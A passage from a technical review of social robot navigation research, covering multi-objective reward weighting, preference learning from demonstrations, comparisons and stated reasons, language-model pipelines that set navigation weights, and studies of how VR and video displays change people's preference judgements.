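Seven settings cannot cover every preference. For example, a user might want the robot to approach along a particular curve, which no limit on speed or distance would produce. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) therefore turns a demonstration into an objective whose weight the user can raise or lower.

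Their reward vector has four parts, and the robot receives a reward for each part five times per second:

| Part | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 125 per metre of progress towards the goal, −1,000 for a collision | Always 1 |
| Distance | −10 at 0.3 m from the person, −3.5 at 1 m, 0 beyond 2 m | Adjustable |
| Efficiency | −10 at every step | Adjustable |
| Demonstration | Between −10 and 0, depending on how well the behaviour fits the demonstration | Adjustable |

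The three adjustable weights add up to 1. Because the core weight is fixed, users can't switch off collision avoidance, but if the numbers were badly chosen, they could still make the collision penalty relatively small. With all the adjustable weight on efficiency, a nine-metre trip earns 1,125 points for progress and loses about 865 in the 17.3 seconds that trips took on average. An immediate crash would lose 1,000 points, so it would score better than finishing the trip only if the trip took more than 42 seconds. This safety margin is much wider than in the weighted sum at the start of this section. De Heuvel and colleagues also don't discount later rewards, so the progress reward doesn't favour quick arrivals and only the efficiency weight determines how much time matters.

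A conventional critic estimates a single total for each possible command. Here the critic estimates a separate total for each objective. Suppose that it predicts the following totals for two commands, and that all other objectives are equal:

| Command | Distance | Efficiency | Total if distance counts 20% | Total if distance counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −120 | −600 | −504 | −216 |
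| Wide arc | −20 | −680 | −548 | −152 |

The robot should drive straight on for the first user and take the arc for the second. In this example, only the weights change between users and the separate estimates stay the same, so the comparison is easy to redo. In practice, the estimates also depend on how the robot will drive later, so the critic also receives the weights as an input.

De Heuvel and colleagues use an existing algorithm, PD-MORL, with several additions that help one network cover all combinations of weights. For example, it trains in parallel on different regions of the weight space and reuses stored experience under weights other than those the robot had at the time. It also penalises the policy when its estimated values for the objectives are out of proportion to the user's weights.

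#### Rankings from a single demonstration

To infer a reward for the demonstration objective from comparisons, the researchers also need examples of worse behaviour. D-REX, short for disturbance-based reward extrapolation, creates these examples artificially:

1. Train a network to copy the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run this network many times while replacing a growing share of its commands with random ones, here from none up to 20%.
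3. Rank each trajectory with less noise above each one with more.
4. Train a reward network on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The method does not require anyone to answer questions, but it assumes that random commands make a trajectory worse by the demonstrator's standards. This is plausible if the demonstration was good. However, this noise also makes the robot drive worse in general. In de Heuvel's tests, core rewards fell as noise increased, so the reward network may partly have learned to recognise competent driving instead of a particular style.

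De Heuvel and colleagues designed the demonstration themselves instead of collecting it from a user. The robot drives straight up to the person, turns left at a distance of 1 m, circles the person clockwise and then heads for the goal. They chose this pattern because it is slow and keeps the robot close to the person, which conflicts with both other objectives and makes the pattern's influence easy to see. Software repeated it in 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can reproduce and adjust a style, but not whether it can capture what someone likes.

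#### Results in simulation and on two robots

De Heuvel and colleagues tested one trained policy with 33 combinations of weights, each in 100 simulated scenes. The policy reached the goal in all 3,300 runs. With full weight on the demonstration, the Fréchet distance between its path and the pattern averaged 0.41 m. This distance is roughly the largest gap between two paths when both are followed from start to finish. The circle around the person was recognisable, but its corners were less sharp.

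With full weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a policy trained only on the core reward. People in the group's earlier drawing study chose a similar distance, 1.1 m on average. If users in these scenes wanted a similar distance, the maximum weight would suit the average user, and those who wanted more room could not get it.

As a baseline, the researchers fed random weights into a standard training algorithm, much as Choi and colleagues had done, but it succeeded in only 45 to 55% of runs. This simpler approach worked for the NAVER policy, so the low success rate may depend on the task, the network or the amount of training.

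The simulated person stood still during training. When a person walked towards the robot at 0.5 m/s in a later test, the robot still avoided collisions and responded to the distance and efficiency weights, but it swerved more abruptly and often did not complete the circle.

The researchers then ran the policy on two physical robots, the small Turtlebot it had trained with in simulation and a Toyota Human Support Robot it had never controlled. Neither hit anything, and both changed their paths as the weights changed. The Turtlebot reproduced the pattern better, while the Toyota robot kept more distance. Both wobbled at the highest distance weight, and the weights had less effect when the person was walking. The robots received the exact positions of the goal and the person from an external source, so the test did not cover detecting people. The researchers set the weights themselves, and nobody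 rated the result.

### Estimating a user's weights

Few users could say whether distance should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compare several ways of estimating the weights from input that people can give more easily. Their simulated robot searches houses for objects and has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which means avoiding both collisions with furniture and places where the robot could get stuck. No people walk around in these houses, so the study covers personal preferences in navigation but not comfort near a robot.

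With three objectives, a user with a sleeping child might want weights of 0 for time, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety, while a user in a hurry might want 1, 0 and 0. A single policy trained on random weights in 10,000 houses can serve both, but its success rate varied with the weights. It found the object in 60% of runs with equal weights, 68% with priority on exploring the house and 50% with priority on safety. Hwang and colleagues treat success as something every user expects, but a user who changes the weights could lower it without knowing.

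After training, the policy stays fixed, and the only unknowns are the five weights. Hwang and colleagues estimate them in three ways:

- **From a demonstration:** The user steers the robot once. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the policy would most probably have given the same commands, by minimising −Σ ln π(a|s, w), where π(a|s, w) is the probability of command a in situation s with weights w.
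- **From comparisons:** The user chooses between two trajectories, or between two groups of trajectories. All the trajectories in a group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between the groups clearer. The Bradley-Terry model, or a similar calculation for groups, then narrows down the weights.
- **From an instruction:** ChatGPT turns a written request into weights.

The researchers tested these methods on five scenarios for which experts had set the weights. Similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between estimated and expert weights, so 1 is a perfect match. The win rate is how often people who had read a scenario chose the trajectory produced for it over one produced for another scenario, so guessing would give 50%.

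| Input | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 500 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.90 | not tested |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| 1 instruction | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Five equal weights, which contain no information about the user, have a similarity of 0.45 to an expert who cares about only one objective and 0.63 to one who cares equally about two, so the reported similarities are less impressive than they look. Each scenario gave priority to one or two objectives, so the 50 single comparisons did worse than equal weights, and the instruction may have done no better than equal weights. Group comparisons did clearly better, but the best win rate is only 15 points above guessing.

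Grouping trajectories also reduces the user's effort by less than it reduces the number of answers, because the user still has just as many trajectories to watch. Fifty pairs of single trajectories, 25 pairs of groups of two and 10 pairs of groups of five all contain 100 trajectories.

De Heuvel and colleagues object that reducing a demonstration to a few weights can lose its finer traits. If a user steers the robot in an arc around a sofa, Hwang's method only estimates how much safety and time seem to matter to the user. The Bonn method keeps the arc as an objective, and the user can adjust its weight after training. But each new demonstration requires retraining the policy, because the demonstration reward is part of the training.

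Weighted sums also exclude some reasonable compromises. Suppose that a quick pass scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a wide detour scores 0 and 10, and a moderate curve scores 4 for both. The curve is Pareto-optimal, but with any weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5. A user who dislikes both extremes could keep adjusting the weights without ever seeing the curve.

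Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume preferences are linear and stay constant. The assumption that they stay constant is easier to relax once a policy accepts new weights at any moment. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) updates the weights during use based on what the user says.

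## Preferences given in words and tied to a situation

A choice between two trajectories does not show the reason for it. Suppose robot A passes someone slowly, on the left and with a metre to spare, while robot B passes quickly, on the right and much closer. If the person chooses A, they could care about speed, side or distance. If they add "because it kept its distance", distance becomes the most likely explanation. If they also say "I was carrying hot soup", they tie the preference to a situation, and the robot may be free to pass closer at other times.

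### What a reason adds

A reward network trained on preferences without reasons can learn to reward a feature that only happens to accompany good behaviour, a problem known as causal confusion. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using simulated robot arms that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. After the researchers swapped the colours, a conventional Bradley-Terry network that learned from images gave the correct trajectory the higher reward in only 17% of pairs, so it had mostly learned to reward choosing the red cube.

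Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a reason such as "the cube is larger". It turns each trajectory and each reason into a list of numbers, φ and ψ, and splits φ into a remainder and a part that points in the direction of the reason:

(φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training makes this part account for the choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder, so colour can explain little of the choice. With the colours swapped, accuracy rose to 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. Training on four tasks without reasons gave 53%.

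People don't have to explain every choice. In a version without images, a network given reasons for a quarter of the choices reached 78%, compared with 54% for one given none. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct.

### PREDILECT: from an explanation to a moment

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, collected real explanations for social navigation. Participants watched two clips, picked one and could type why. GPT-4 received the explanation with a list of features (distance to the goal, distance to people and speed). For each feature the explanation mentioned, GPT-4 returned whether the participant liked the behaviour and whether the value was high or low. For example, one participant wrote that the robot was "less close to hitting a human/wall" and "moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 turned this into positive judgements of high distance to people and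 low speed.

Software then looks for the matching moments in the preferred clip. It calculates each feature at every time step and selects the stretch of a fixed length where the value is highest or lowest. Holk and colleagues call this stretch a highlight. Suppose that the preferred clip has six time steps and a highlight covers two:

| Time step | Distance to nearest person | Speed | Highlight |
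|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 m | 0.5 m/s | High distance |
| 2 | 1.9 m | 0.6 m/s | High distance |
| 3 | 1.3 m | 0.4 m/s | |
| 4 | 0.9 m | 0.2 m/s | Low speed |
| 5 | 1.2 m | 0.3 m/s | Low speed |
| 6 | 1.8 m | 0.5 m/s | |

The reward network learns from the choice and the highlights together:

loss = comparison loss − α₊ × reward in positive highlights + α₋ × reward in negative highlights

The comparison loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one, and the two α values set how much the highlights count. Within a highlight, earlier steps count for less. Training therefore raises the predicted reward at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 in particular. (The published formulas have the opposite signs, but the text describes the version above.)

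The speed highlight is correctly placed on the slow pass. The distance highlight is placed on the start of the clip, when the robot is far from everyone, although the participant was probably thinking of step 4. The network can still learn that more distance is better, but not how much is enough during a pass. If most highlights are positive, the network can also reduce its loss by raising the reward everywhere, because the comparison loss does not depend on the overall reward level. The output layer limits this by keeping each step's reward between −1 and 1.

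#### The simulated experiment

Holk and colleagues first tested PREDILECT on two standard simulated tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target and a two-legged body runs. A program chose between clips according to the true reward and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. It also supplied the features for the highlights directly, so they did not use the language model in this test. PREDILECT learned faster with 200 comparisons than the ordinary method did with 400. In the running task, it reached a final reward of 2,378, while training on highlights alone, without the choices, reached 635 with 200 comparisons and 968 with 400.

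These explanations were unusually informative because the program highlighted running speed in one task and distance to the target in the other, which make up most of the true reward. A person's reasons will rarely cover so much of the reward.

#### The user study

For the navigation test, the researchers recruited 43 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. The remaining 40 watched a simulated Pepper robot move among three people to collect a star. They imagined being the people in the scene and judged both their comfort and how well the robot reached its goal. Twenty participants only made choices, and the other twenty could also explain them. Each participant judged 20 pairs, giving 400 answers per group.

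Participants had no preference for 13.75% of pairs. When participants in the PREDILECT group had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time. If both groups had no preference equally often, about 210 of that group's 400 answers came with a reason.

The PREDILECT policy settled at a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained on choices alone. The difference is hard to interpret as a gain in comfort because nobody rated the trained robots. If the researchers scored each policy with the reward inferred from its own group, the two numbers aren't on the same scale.

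In another test, the researchers kept only the highlights about safety, such as distance to people and walls. The resulting robot maintained a stronger repulsion from people during training, while the repulsion gradually weakened in the robot trained on choices alone. This shows that highlights can steer a policy, but the researchers chose which ones to keep.

Measured against a human labeller's output, GPT-4 identified the right features 86% of the time, the right judgement 77% and the right level (high or low) 80%. If GPT-4 misses a feature, the method can still use the participant's choice. Inventing a feature is worse, because the reward network then learns from a reason the participant never gave. GPT-4 invented 11.5% of the features it reported. Many errors matched the prompt's general description of the robot's goal, so GPT-4 may have filled in what a participant would plausibly want.

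#### Reasons or just restraint?

The highlight terms regularise the reward network, meaning they add a constraint on what it can learn. An experiment by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that part of the benefit could come simply from having a constraint. People made 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network had to predict both the choice and the reasons. Three annotators judged the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each method's paths, at two weights for the inferred reward.

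| What the reward network learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or jumpy rewards | 68% | 82% |
| All of these | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a lot, but a simple penalty that required no extra human effort helped at least as much. PREDILECT's baseline used only choices, so we can't separate the effect of reasons from that of a penalty in that study. The off-road drives had only fixed obstacles, and reasons may matter more around people, where a choice has more possible explanations.

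Both methods also depend on a fixed list of features or reasons, which has the same gaps as the hand-picked features in earlier sections. PREDILECT's list also cannot represent conditions, so "too fast for a room with children in it" would become a judgement about speed in every setting.

### Changing priorities with a sentence

A user can also change a robot's priorities without comparing anything. In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) connect a language model to a conventional planner, which repeatedly looks for the path with the lowest total cost. The language model rates the importance of each cost from 0 to 10, and software divides each rating by the average to get that cost's weight. In one test, all five ratings started at 5, so every weight was 1. After the model processed a picture of a narrow,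 crowded passage, the ratings for staying on the path rose to 8 and the rating for keeping up speed fell to 4. The average rating was now 6.6, so the corresponding weights became 1.21 and 0.61.

Collision limits are separate from these costs, and no sentence changes them. None of the simulated corridor runs, ten per instruction, ended in a collision. The averages show how the robot responded to different wording:

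| Added instruction | Closest distance to a person | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 m | 2.49 m/s |
| Drive carefully | 0.15 m | 1.38 m/s |
| You are in a hospital | 0.25 m | 1.41 m/s |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.16 m | 1.74 m/s |

"Carefully" made the robot slow down but not keep more distance, though many users would have meant both. The explicit request worked much better, but the robot still came closer than 1.5 m because doing so was penalised but not forbidden.

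The system applies the latest instruction and gives earlier ones less emphasis. It doesn't store separate preferences for kitchens and corridors, so the user would have to instruct it again whenever the situation changed.

### Rules with conditions

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, by Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), adds such a memory. Three models work one after another:

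1. **Scene description:** A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, lists the objects in the camera image and their approximate distances, the room type, the lighting and whether people are present. It also writes a short summary.
2. **Rule list:** A language model compares the user's sentence with the stored rules and then adds, changes or deletes a rule. Each rule is in plain language and comes with its conditions and an explanation.
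3. **Weights:** Another language model picks the rules that apply to the current scene and turns them into four numbers between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance to objects, distance to people and speed.

The numbers go into an adjustable policy like those described in the previous section, so a new rule requires no training. Users can also read the list and correct it.

The conditions under which a preference applies are harder to get right than the preference itself. If the user doesn't mention any, the language model can fill them in from the current scene. Someone who says "keep clear of people" in a bright kitchen might mean that kitchen, all kitchens or everywhere. A rule limited to kitchens won't apply in the hallway, but applying it everywhere may make the robot useless in a crowded shop.

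#### How accurate the weights are

Sethuraman and colleagues wrote reference weights of 0, 0.5 or 1 for 27 indoor scenes and measured how far the pipeline's weights were from them. The mean error was 0.10 with Mistral Large, 0.14 with GPT-4o, 0.19 with GPT-4o mini and 0.44 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's error is larger than the 0.33 that answering 0.5 every time would give if the three reference levels were equally common. Its largest error, 0.81, appears to be on distance to people. Restricting the answers to steps of 0.1 mattered less than the choice of model.

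In a user study, 24 people looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described how they would like a robot to move there. GPT-4o and Mistral Large each turned the descriptions into rules and weights, and participants rated the results side by side on seven-point scales. Mistral scored higher than GPT-4o for how easy the rules were to interpret (6.35 vs. 6.08) and for the explanations of the rules (5.88 vs. 5.29). Ratings of the weighting step did not differ significantly.

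The participants never saw a robot act on their rules, so the ratings measure whether people recognised their own wishes in the text. The researchers had also asked them to comment on route length, distance and speed, the same things the four weights cover. People given no such guidance may want things that the weights cannot express.

### "Keep clear of people", from sentence to path

The researchers tested the whole pipeline on a Toyota Human Support Robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. One instruction, used in all three places, was to stay as far from people as possible. The language model turned it into a rule that raised the weight for distance to people to at least 0.8 whenever the camera showed a person. The policy then used that weight to choose the robot's movements. The table gives averages over five runs per condition, with fixed start and goal positions in each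 place.

| Place and instruction | Distance to people | Speed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, none | 1.01 m | 0.23 m/s | 2.82 m |
| Office, keep clear of people | 1.25 m | 0.17 m/s | 2.66 m |
| Office, slow down near people | 1.07 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.83 m |
| Home, none | 1.42 m | 0.24 m/s | 3.26 m |
| Home, keep clear of people | 2.01 m | 0.09 m/s | 3.88 m |
| Home, take a short route | 1.94 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.96 m |
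| Supermarket, none | 0.94 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.31 m |
| Supermarket, keep clear of people | 1.23 m | 0.12 m/s | 3.28 m |

The robot kept more distance in all three places, and the differences were large compared with the variation between runs. In the supermarket, this made its path about 40% longer. In a separate test there, it stayed slightly farther from glass bottles when told to (1.06 m instead of 0.94 m).

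But the robot also slowed down, which nobody had asked for. At home, its speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. Dividing path length by speed suggests the trip took about 43 seconds instead of 14, so the person had more room but had the robot around for three times as long. The language model sets all four weights each time, so an instruction about distance can also change the weight for speed.

In the short-route runs at home, the robot took the shortest path but was just as slow and stayed almost as far from the person, at 1.94 m. Most of the extra distance at home therefore appeared without an instruction to keep clear, which makes the result there harder to explain. The measure may contribute because it averages distance over the whole trip, so a robot that lingers far from someone gets a higher average even if it passes them just as closely. A better test would use the closest approach together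 with ratings from the people the robot passed, which these runs did not include.

### When the scene or the rules are wrong

A rule can only apply correctly if the scene description is right. For example, a rule about glass bottles has no effect if the description omits the bottles. On 70 indoor photographs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Sethuraman and colleagues chose for its speed, named the room type correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. The best of the five other models found 54.2%. The researchers also warn that a model may report a person who isn't there or miss one who is, which would suddenly change the weights.

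Moving crowds are harder to interpret than photographs of rooms. For *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) took 60 scenes from SCAND, a Texas dataset of robots driven by joystick, and asked at least five people per scene where pedestrians were, how they moved and how they interacted with the robot. They put the same 4,968 questions to vision-language models and to a set of handwritten rules that used the pedestrians' tracked positions. Each score is the probability of agreeing with a participant's answer.

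| Source of the answers | All questions | Questions about movement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Handwritten rules | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Average participant | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The best model did about as well as a single participant and slightly worse than simple rules. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a robot that already tracks people with other sensors has little reason to rely on a language model to detect them. Munje and colleagues suggest testing systems that combine the models with specialised software for the tasks the models do badly.

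Sethuraman's group suggests having several models check one another's output. When preferences contradict each other, the pipeline currently deletes the old rule and stores the new one. The researchers think the robot should ask the user instead of leaving the decision to the language model. Asking would help when one person changes their mind, but in a shared home the two rules may come from different people. The stored conditions cover the room, lighting, objects and human presence, but not who stated the preference.

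Instructions can also conflict with the interests of bystanders. *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark for navigation instructions, includes a task in which the user tells the robot to hurry to a forklift and lets it ignore safety signs. Reaching the forklift counts as success whether or not the robot obeys the signs, although other people in a warehouse may depend on them. In the 2026 pipeline, the language model checks new rules against two fixed objectives, reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so a rule that merely makes bystanders uncomfortable would pass.

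### Slow models and fast control

On the robot, describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules took 5.9 and setting the weights took 3.3, so a new instruction takes about 19 seconds to affect the robot's movement. A robot among people usually needs new movement commands at least ten times a second, according to *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026).

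Sethuraman and colleagues run control separately from the language models. The policy keeps steering and avoiding collisions with its latest weights until the language models finish and replace them. Chen's group tested a similar separation on LISN. Their language model took about 7 seconds per decision and the controller 5 milliseconds. The robot succeeded in 91% of runs on average, and in every run when it had to follow a doctor through a hospital. Two systems that waited for a language model before each movement decision never succeeded in following the doctor, even though one of them needed only 1.8 seconds per decision. In the successful system, the language model marks the doctor once and the fast controller tracks the mark. That system also had better tools for recognising objects, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

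Separate control keeps the robot moving safely, but the preference can still take effect too late. Even when the rule already exists, the pipeline needs about 13 seconds after a person comes into view to describe the scene and set new weights. At its normal supermarket speed, the robot covers 2.6 m in that time, more than the whole 2.3 m trip in the test. This delay matters little for conditions such as the room or the lighting, but someone who walks around a corner may have passed the robot before it starts to keep clear of them.

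## Studies that collect preferences, and how the display changes the answers

Most of the people whose answers trained the rewards described so far gave them without a robot nearby. CHOP's annotators looked at still images from the robot's camera, CRED's participants saw arrows on a picture, and the people who explained their choices for PREDILECT imagined being in a simulated scene. If they would have chosen differently with the robot driving towards them, a reward could fit their answers and still make the robot behave in ways they dislike.

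### Four kinds of display

| Display | What a participant can perceive | What is missing | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from above | The whole path and everyone's position | Depth and a sense of the robot's size | Few, and it works online |
| Video from the person's viewpoint | The robot as it approaches | Depth, and the freedom to look around | Few, and it works online |
| Virtual reality (VR) | A life-size robot, with depth and free head movement | Physical risk, and often sound | Headset, lab time, possible motion sickness |
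| Real robot | Everything, including noise and physical presence | Exact repetition | Robot, room, staff, safety precautions |

Videos of simulated robots can also show driving that would be too dangerous to stage. Partly for this reason, Bachiller-Burgos's group, whose raters viewed the robots from above, collected 4,245 simulated trajectories and 182 real ones. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), participants met a real robot and rated it immediately afterwards. The study reports that one navigation program failed to anticipate a person at a blind corner and drove the robot onto their foot.

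*Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot seemed less disturbing from above than from the position of the walker closest to its path, and about as disturbing as from the position of the farthest walker. In the study, 24 people rated identical drives through two groups of walkers. They saw each drive from above, from the closest walker's position (0.95 m from the robot at the closest point) and from that of the farthest walker in the group (2.53 m). The disturbance score combined ratings of how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird the robot seemed. Averaged over three versions of the robot's behaviour, it was 2.7 out of 7 for the closest walker, 2.3 from above and 2.2 for the farthest walker. Ratings of how warm and friendly the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the overhead view and either of the others.

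Interacting with a robot, rather than watching recordings, can also change people's impressions of it. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, compared a real laboratory with a browser-based simulation of it. In each setting, 40 people followed a robot around obstacles and to pictures on easels, and another 40 watched recordings of them. The differences were small and depended on the task. People who followed the real robot around obstacles rated its competence 4.65 out of 7, while those who watched the recordings rated it 5.05. In the picture task, people who took part gave higher ratings than those who watched (5.56 against 5.20, with both settings combined). Discomfort did not differ significantly, but people found the simulated versions more mentally demanding.

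The online participants received $5 for an estimated 20 minutes, which matches the laboratory rate of $15 an hour. Online studies therefore save more on rooms, staff and scheduling than on pay.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. An early pilot, *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, found moderate to high agreement between live and video trials in people's opinions about the direction from which a robot approached them. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, compared VR, a screen and a real robot and found no significant differences in trust or engagement. But Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, found that people guarding computer servers with robots reported different workloads and used different strategies in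 a virtual building than in a real one.

These studies mostly compare ratings. Researchers who train a reward network on comparisons need to know, more specifically, whether a person would still choose the same trajectory in a different display.

### The same 25 pairs in three displays

De Heuvel and colleagues, at the University of Bonn and KTH in Stockholm, tested this in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025). They generated 500 pairs of collision-free trajectories with EnQuery, so both robots in a pair drove through the same scene. Each of the 31 participants judged 25 randomly chosen pairs in all three displays: VR, video from above and video from the person's viewpoint. This gave 75 answers per person and 2,325 in total.

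In VR, participants wore a headset and stood where the simulated person would be. The first-person video showed the robot from the same place, with a camera that turned to follow it. The overhead video showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin representing the person. The two trajectories always played one after the other. Participants could not replay them and had to choose one, even if they had no preference.

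The researchers randomised the order of the three displays for each participant so that practice and fatigue would not consistently favour one display. They also shuffled the 25 pairs within each display, but participants may still have remembered some pairs from earlier rounds.

#### What participants thought of the displays

After each display, participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales. De Heuvel and colleagues analysed each question with a Friedman test, which ranks each participant's three ratings and checks whether some displays consistently rank higher. Where the test found a difference, they compared the displays in pairs with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive.

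Participants were more confident in their judgements in VR than with either video. They also found VR more immersive, more fun and less boring. Compared with the first-person video, VR gave them a clearer sense of space and made it easier to express preferences, but it had no significant advantage over the overhead video on either question.

At the end, participants ranked the three displays. VR came first for 81.2% on usefulness and for 90.6% on which display they intended to use. Chi-square tests showed that the first choices on both questions were far from evenly spread, and follow-up z-tests put VR ahead of each video. Nobody put the first-person video first for intended use. Rankings for ease of use did not differ significantly. (The two percentages correspond to 26 and 29 of 32 people, so the rankings may include a participant whom the researchers otherwise excluded because of technical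 problems.)

These results are a good reason to expect that volunteers will tolerate more questions in VR. They don't show that the answers are more accurate, since people can feel confident about a choice they would reverse in front of a real robot.

### How often the answers agreed

For each participant, de Heuvel and colleagues calculated the share of pairs on which the answers in two displays matched. Guessing would give 50%.

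| Displays compared | Average agreement | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| VR and video from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| VR and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| The two videos | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

With only two possible answers, a participant's three answers to a pair either all match or split two to one. An average agreement of 68% therefore means that people chose the same trajectory in all three displays for only about 52% of pairs, or 13 out of 25. Random guessing would produce three matching answers for 25% of pairs.

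De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between displays and advise researchers to use the same display throughout a dataset. The advice is sensible, but the agreement figures don't show that the display caused the changes. No participant judged the same pair twice in the same display, so nobody knows how often their answers would have changed without a change of display. If a person has an 80% chance of picking the trajectory they really prefer, two independent answers match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain all of the disagreement between displays.

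The result for the two videos and the results for VR are also nearly the same. If immersion had a strong effect on people's choices, the two videos should agree with each other more than either agrees with VR. They agreed slightly less. (They do differ in viewpoint, which could have an effect of its own.)

De Heuvel and colleagues also note that participants varied considerably. Even if everyone had the same underlying agreement rate, chance alone would give results based on 25 pairs a standard deviation of about nine points. That explains nearly all the variation between VR and the overhead video, but not the 14 points between the two videos.

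#### What repeated pairs would show

Repeating some pairs within each display would separate the two explanations. Suppose that people make random errors at the same rate in every display. The agreement between repeated answers in one display then determines how many of their underlying preferences must have changed between displays to bring the average down to 68%:

| Agreement when a pair is repeated in the same display | Preferences that differ between two displays |
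|---|---|
| 68% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 100% | 32% |

Studies of other tasks suggest quite different values for the first column. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, almost exactly the Bonn-KTH figure, even though the display had not changed. Agreement was 73.9% for preferences that people had called strong and 58.6% for slight ones. However, three days is much longer than the gap between two displays in a one-hour session, and people could call a tie the second time, which also lowered agreement.

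People who rate scenes with robots can be more consistent. In *SocNav1* (2019), three people each scored 200 still scenes twice. Their two sets of scores agreed with a kappa above 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Bonn-KTH results correspond to a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.38, if participants choose the first and second trajectory equally often. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the version of kappa in *SocNav1* gives partial credit for close scores. Consistency also depends on the question. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored 200 samples twice and were less consistent on a question that involved how efficiently the robot should reach its goal.

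Repeating one question per person is not enough to tell inattention from a real change of mind. In *InterSocialBench* (2026), which uses written scenarios about companion robots, participants' top choices matched on 43 repeated questions and differed on 56, and the researchers could not tell which of the two explained the differences.

Lyu and colleagues used a better design for measuring consistency in their study of robot-arm videos. Each of 42 participants judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats, one after the first 15 pairs and then one after every ten. In the Bonn-KTH study, five repeats per display would have added 15 answers to each person's 75 and produced 465 repeated judgements, enough to estimate consistency to within a few percentage points.

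### What people chose differently

How preferences changed between displays is better evidence of a display effect than how many changed. When a participant preferred different trajectories in two displays, de Heuvel and colleagues compared the two chosen trajectories on length, duration, speed, curvature, closest distance to the person and the area between the trajectory and a straight line. They standardised these measures for each participant because everyone had seen different pairs.

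In VR, participants tended to choose longer, more curved paths, with more clearance from the person, than they did with video. Random mistakes would roughly cancel out, so a consistent shift suggests that the display influenced some choices. The researchers chose not to test these shifts for significance because they had not controlled how the two trajectories in a pair differed. For the same reason, it's unclear what people were responding to. A path that gives someone more room is usually also longer and more curved, so participants in VR may have wanted the clearance and only tolerated the detour.

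One plausible explanation is that a half-metre gap looks adequate from above but feels uncomfortable when a life-size robot is driving through it. That would make VR the better display for questions about distance, although it can exaggerate how much space people need. In *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) found that people were less comfortable with a virtual robot than with a real one and preferred to stay farther from it. In *Assessing perceived discomfort and proxemic behavior*, 32 people also stayed farther from a robot in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings, than from the physical robot, but they did not report more discomfort.

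People want more room from a robot in VR than on video, and less room from a real robot than from a virtual one. The Bonn-KTH study had no real robot, so it can't show whether VR or video gives distances closer to those people would want from one.

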